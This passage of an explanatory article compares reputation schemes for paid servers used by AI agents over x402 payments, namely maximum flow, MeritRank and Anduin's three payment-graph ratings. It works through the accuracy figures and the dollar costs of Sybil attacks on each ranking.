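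Sources disagree about whether maximum flow also protects the ranking. Stannat and colleagues write that it does, while Loiseau lists it as protecting scores but not ranks. An example supports Loiseau. Suppose you trust the invoice server with 5 units and the translation server with 3, and the invoice server's endorsement passes another 3 to the translation server. The translation server then leads by 6 to 5. If the invoice server's operator moves the endorsement so that it comes from a new identity that nobody trusts, it no longer carries any of your trust, and the translation server's score falls to 3. The invoice server now ranks first, although its own score is still 5.

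### What MeritRank accepts instead

Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, try to limit what attackers gain from Sybil attacks rather than prevent the attacks. They conjecture that no reputation system can cover every kind of contribution, work without trusted parties and fully resist Sybils at the same time. Their weaker goal, Sybil tolerance, is to keep the reputation an attacker gains through Sybils below a fixed multiple of the reputation it gained through honest work, however many Sybils it creates.

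One way to achieve this is to score servers by random walks. Your client starts at your position, follows links at random and counts how often it reaches each server. If the walk has a 40% chance of stopping at each step, a walk that enters the attacker's group makes 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 further visits on average. The attacker can split those visits among two Sybils or 2,000 without increasing the total.

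Nasrulin and colleagues also lower a participant's score when most walks to it pass through the same identity. This penalises Sybils connected to the rest of the network through a single attacker, but also honest newcomers who have only one supporter.

The researchers tested these rules on about three years of forum activity by 2,057 people at MakerDAO, an online organisation whose members vote on how to run it. The simulated attacker was one of the ten people with the highest reputations. Both penalties limited the attacker's gain. Letting old reputation fade increased that gain, because the attacker could add new Sybils every week and fresh feedback counted for more. The researchers measured the loss of useful information only by how far scores moved from their original values, so the test doesn't show whether the new scores were more or less accurate.

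### How Anduin ranks a server you have never used

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply maximum flow to x402 payments in *Anduin*. They work at Circle, which issues USDC, the stablecoin used in most x402 payments. They argue that voluntary ratings are too rare to rely on, citing fewer than 4,000 on ERC-8004. But that figure fits only Ethereum. Their source, Xiong and colleagues, counted about 155,000 reports across three networks.

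Anduin links buyers to the providers they have paid in the past 90 days. To rate a provider that you have never used, it looks for routes with three steps:

- from you to a provider you already pay
- from that provider to another of its customers
- from that customer to the new provider

Suppose you have paid a translation service $4. Customer A has paid $8 to the translation service and $8 to the invoice server, and customer B has paid $1 to each. Anduin offers three ways to turn these payments into a score for the invoice server.

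The flow rating is the ordinary maximum flow. Your own link to the translation service carries only $4, so the score is 4. This rating often can't distinguish between good candidates, because several can reach the same limit.

The summation rating calculates a contribution from each customer separately. For each provider that you and the customer have both paid, it takes the smaller of the two payments. It adds these amounts and caps the total at what the customer has paid the new provider. Customer A contributes $4 and customer B contributes $1, so the score is 5.

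The amplified rating multiplies your $4 by the number of customers who have paid both the translation service and the invoice server. There are two, so your link can carry $8. Customers A and B can carry $9 between them, so the score is the smaller amount, 8. Both higher scores are based on the idea that two customers who independently choose the same provider are better evidence than one.

### Why fake links cost real money

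An attacker who pays itself moves money between its own wallets and loses only the network fee, which Ramji and colleagues put at 1.7 cents on average. But those payments alone don't give a fake server a score, because every route has to pass through a provider you already use. To build a route, the attacker has to pay that provider and can't get the money back.

Under the amplified rating, an attacker could use two wallets to raise a fake server's score to 8, matching the invoice server. Each wallet would pay the translation service $4, then send $4 to the fake server. The attacker would get back the money sent to the fake server, so the total cost would be $8 plus about 7 cents in fees.

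A simpler rule might count the customers who have paid both the new provider and a provider you also use. Shops use this method, called collaborative filtering, to recommend what similar customers bought. The invoice server would score two under this rule. An attacker needs three wallets to beat that score, each paying a cent to the translation service and a cent to the fake server, at a total cost of about 13 cents.

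Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends m dollars at your known providers can't raise a fake server's score above m under any of the three ratings, however many wallets the attacker uses. This is because all routes to the fake server run through the attacker's wallets, which can't pass on more than they have paid in. The flow rating also caps every provider's score at the total you have spent at your known providers.

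When reports are weighted by stake, an attacker who avoids a penalty gets the whole deposit back. When reports are weighted by payments, the attacker spends the money immediately, and no jury has to take it. However, the attacker also receives the service they paid for, so if they needed $8 worth of translation anyway, the attack would cost them only the fees.

### What the payment data show

The data cover 66,073,201 payments worth $6.1 million, from 23 March to 26 August 2026. They involve 162,882 buyers, 50,390 providers and 16 blockchains, and the median payment was one cent.

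Ramji and colleagues used data from the 90 days up to 21 June to test how well each rating predicted which new provider a buyer would pay next. They considered only providers with at least two customers. Of 136,646 buyers, only 3,656 made another payment in the following 30 days, and 813 of those paid one of these providers for the first time. These 813 buyers had an average of 381 candidate providers each.

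The researchers added a fake provider to the records and calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to move it up all 813 buyers' lists.

| Ranking rule | Ranked the actual next provider first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-ten place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Shared customers (collaborative filtering) | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Shared customers' spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
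| Flow rating | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Summation rating | 20.0% | $4,330 | $961 |
| Amplified rating | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

The paper's main accuracy figure, 23.6%, is for the amplified rating calculated with the logarithm of each payment total. The attack costs in the table are for the version that uses plain dollars plus fees, which had an accuracy of 22.8%. The $8,259 attack cost is 20% of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers had spent, compared with 0.9% for collaborative filtering.

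Anduin's two headline results compare it with different methods. It is far more accurate than ranking by number of customers, but buying first place costs much more in that ranking than in Anduin. Its real advantage is over collaborative filtering, which it matches in accuracy while costing about 23 times as much to attack. The accuracy figures of 22.8%, 23.2% and 23.6% are only about three buyers apart at each step, which could easily be chance.

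How much more an attack costs depends on how the client uses the list. An agent that always takes the top result gets the full protection. If the agent compares prices among the top ten, an attacker needs only $1,145 to appear on every buyer's shortlist.

Buyers also differ widely around the 20% average. One buyer spent $12,612, and an attacker could reach the top of that buyer's list for $291, or 2.3% of that amount. Reaching the 79 biggest spenders, who made up 91% of total spending, would cost $5,490. A thief who wants one rich customer's data would probably find $291 cheap. Under collaborative filtering, the same attack costs $1.86.

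Nobody has yet attacked a live version of Anduin, so all the costs come from simulated attacks on past records. Buyers may also change their habits once they follow Anduin's recommendations.

### What if a known provider is dishonest?

The main guarantee assumes that the attacker owns none of the providers you already pay. Suppose you once paid $4 to a weather service that belongs to the attacker. The attacker sends $4 from each of 25 wallets to the weather service and another $4 from each to the fake server. It keeps all $200 and pays 85 cents in fees for the 50 payments. Each wallet adds 4 to the fake server's score, so the score reaches 100 under the summation and amplified ratings.

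The flow rating would still limit the score to 4, because that is all you paid the weather service. It gives the best protection here, but it ranked the right provider first for only about one buyer in 20. If you had paid the weather service one cent, each extra wallet would add only a cent to the score and cost 3.4 cents in fees. The assumption therefore matters most for buyers who spend dollars rather than cents with each provider. Such buyers may have dozens of known providers, and the assumption fails if even one of them is dishonest.

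The proof also assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker's server, so it doesn't cover an operator who serves real customers well before turning dishonest, or anyone who buys an established server. The amplified rating has a specific weakness in these cases. Suppose you have paid the translation service $4, and one honest customer has paid $100 to the translation service and $100 to the attacker's server. The attacker's server scores 4, because your link to the translation service can carry only $4.

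The attacker adds 24 wallets that each pay a cent to the translation service and a cent to the server. Under the published definition, 25 customers have now paid both, so your link can carry 25 × $4 = $100. The honest customer's payments fill it, and the score rises from 4 to 100. The attack costs 24 cents plus about 82 cents in fees. Under the summation rating, the same wallets would add only 24 cents to the score. The summation rating is therefore safer for servers with real customers, even though the amplified rating did better in the paper's test.

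### Does a payment show that the service was good?

A customer who keeps paying is probably satisfied, but 51.1% of the buyer-provider links in the data consist of a single payment. A buyer who paid once and received nothing leaves the same payment record as one who got a perfect answer and never needed another.

Counting the days on which a buyer paid, rather than the dollars, would give more weight to returning customers. With this measure, the amplified rating ranked the right provider first for 25.5% of buyers, the best result in the paper. An attacker would also need 30 days to fake 30 days of payments, but could prepare many servers in that time. Ramji and colleagues left this version out of their cost comparison because they couldn't put a price on waiting.

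The accuracy test can't settle the question, because it measures which providers buyers chose and not whether they chose well. If 50 buyers had moved to a provider that stole their data, a rating that ranked that provider first would have been counted as correct 50 times. Buyers may also have picked providers from a popular directory, in which case the test partly measures how closely a rating matches that directory.

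Shared wallets make payment records even harder to interpret. A company may pay for all its agents from one address, which mixes the choices of its accounting agent with those of its travel-booking agent. An operator may also collect payments for a reliable invoice tool and a faulty search tool at the same address. Ramji and colleagues suggest giving each agent its own key, so that the graph would show each one as a separate buyer.

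### Free servers, new servers and hidden harm

Anduin can't rate a free server, because nobody pays it. Counting free calls instead of payments wouldn't help, because the protection comes from making an attacker pay someone else. Anduin also can't rate servers whose customers pay by card or monthly invoice.

A new buyer has no known providers and so gets no ratings. Ramji and colleagues suggest starting with an approved list, which brings back the problem of who writes it. After that, a single payment is enough to produce some recommendations. With more history, the candidates included the provider the buyer chose next more often, rising from 70.5% of buyers with 15 days of records to 90.7% with 90 days. But that provider ranked first most often with 30 days of records, because a longer period also brings in more competitors.

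A new server has no score until it receives a payment from a customer who shares a provider with you. An honest operator could speed this up the same way an attacker would, by using a few wallets to pay popular providers and then its own server. The same visibility therefore costs an honest newcomer roughly as much as it costs an attacker, and a well-funded attacker can afford it more easily than a student with a good invoice tool.

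Like reports, payment records miss harm that customers can't see, such as a server copying their invoices. A customer who discovers the theft can do nothing within Anduin except stop paying. Their earlier payments still count in the server's favour for up to 90 days, and other buyers see no warning.

A scorer could combine payments and reports by using payments to decide how much each report counts. In the earlier example, you share $4 of spending with customer A and $1 with customer B, so a report from A could carry four times the weight of one from B. A stranger's 300 new wallets would carry no weight until they had spent money at providers you use. This would also work for free servers, as long as the people reporting on them pay for some other service that you also pay for. But a reporter who pays for the same translation service as you may never have called the server it accuses, and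 Anduin's test offers no evidence of how honest such reporters would be.
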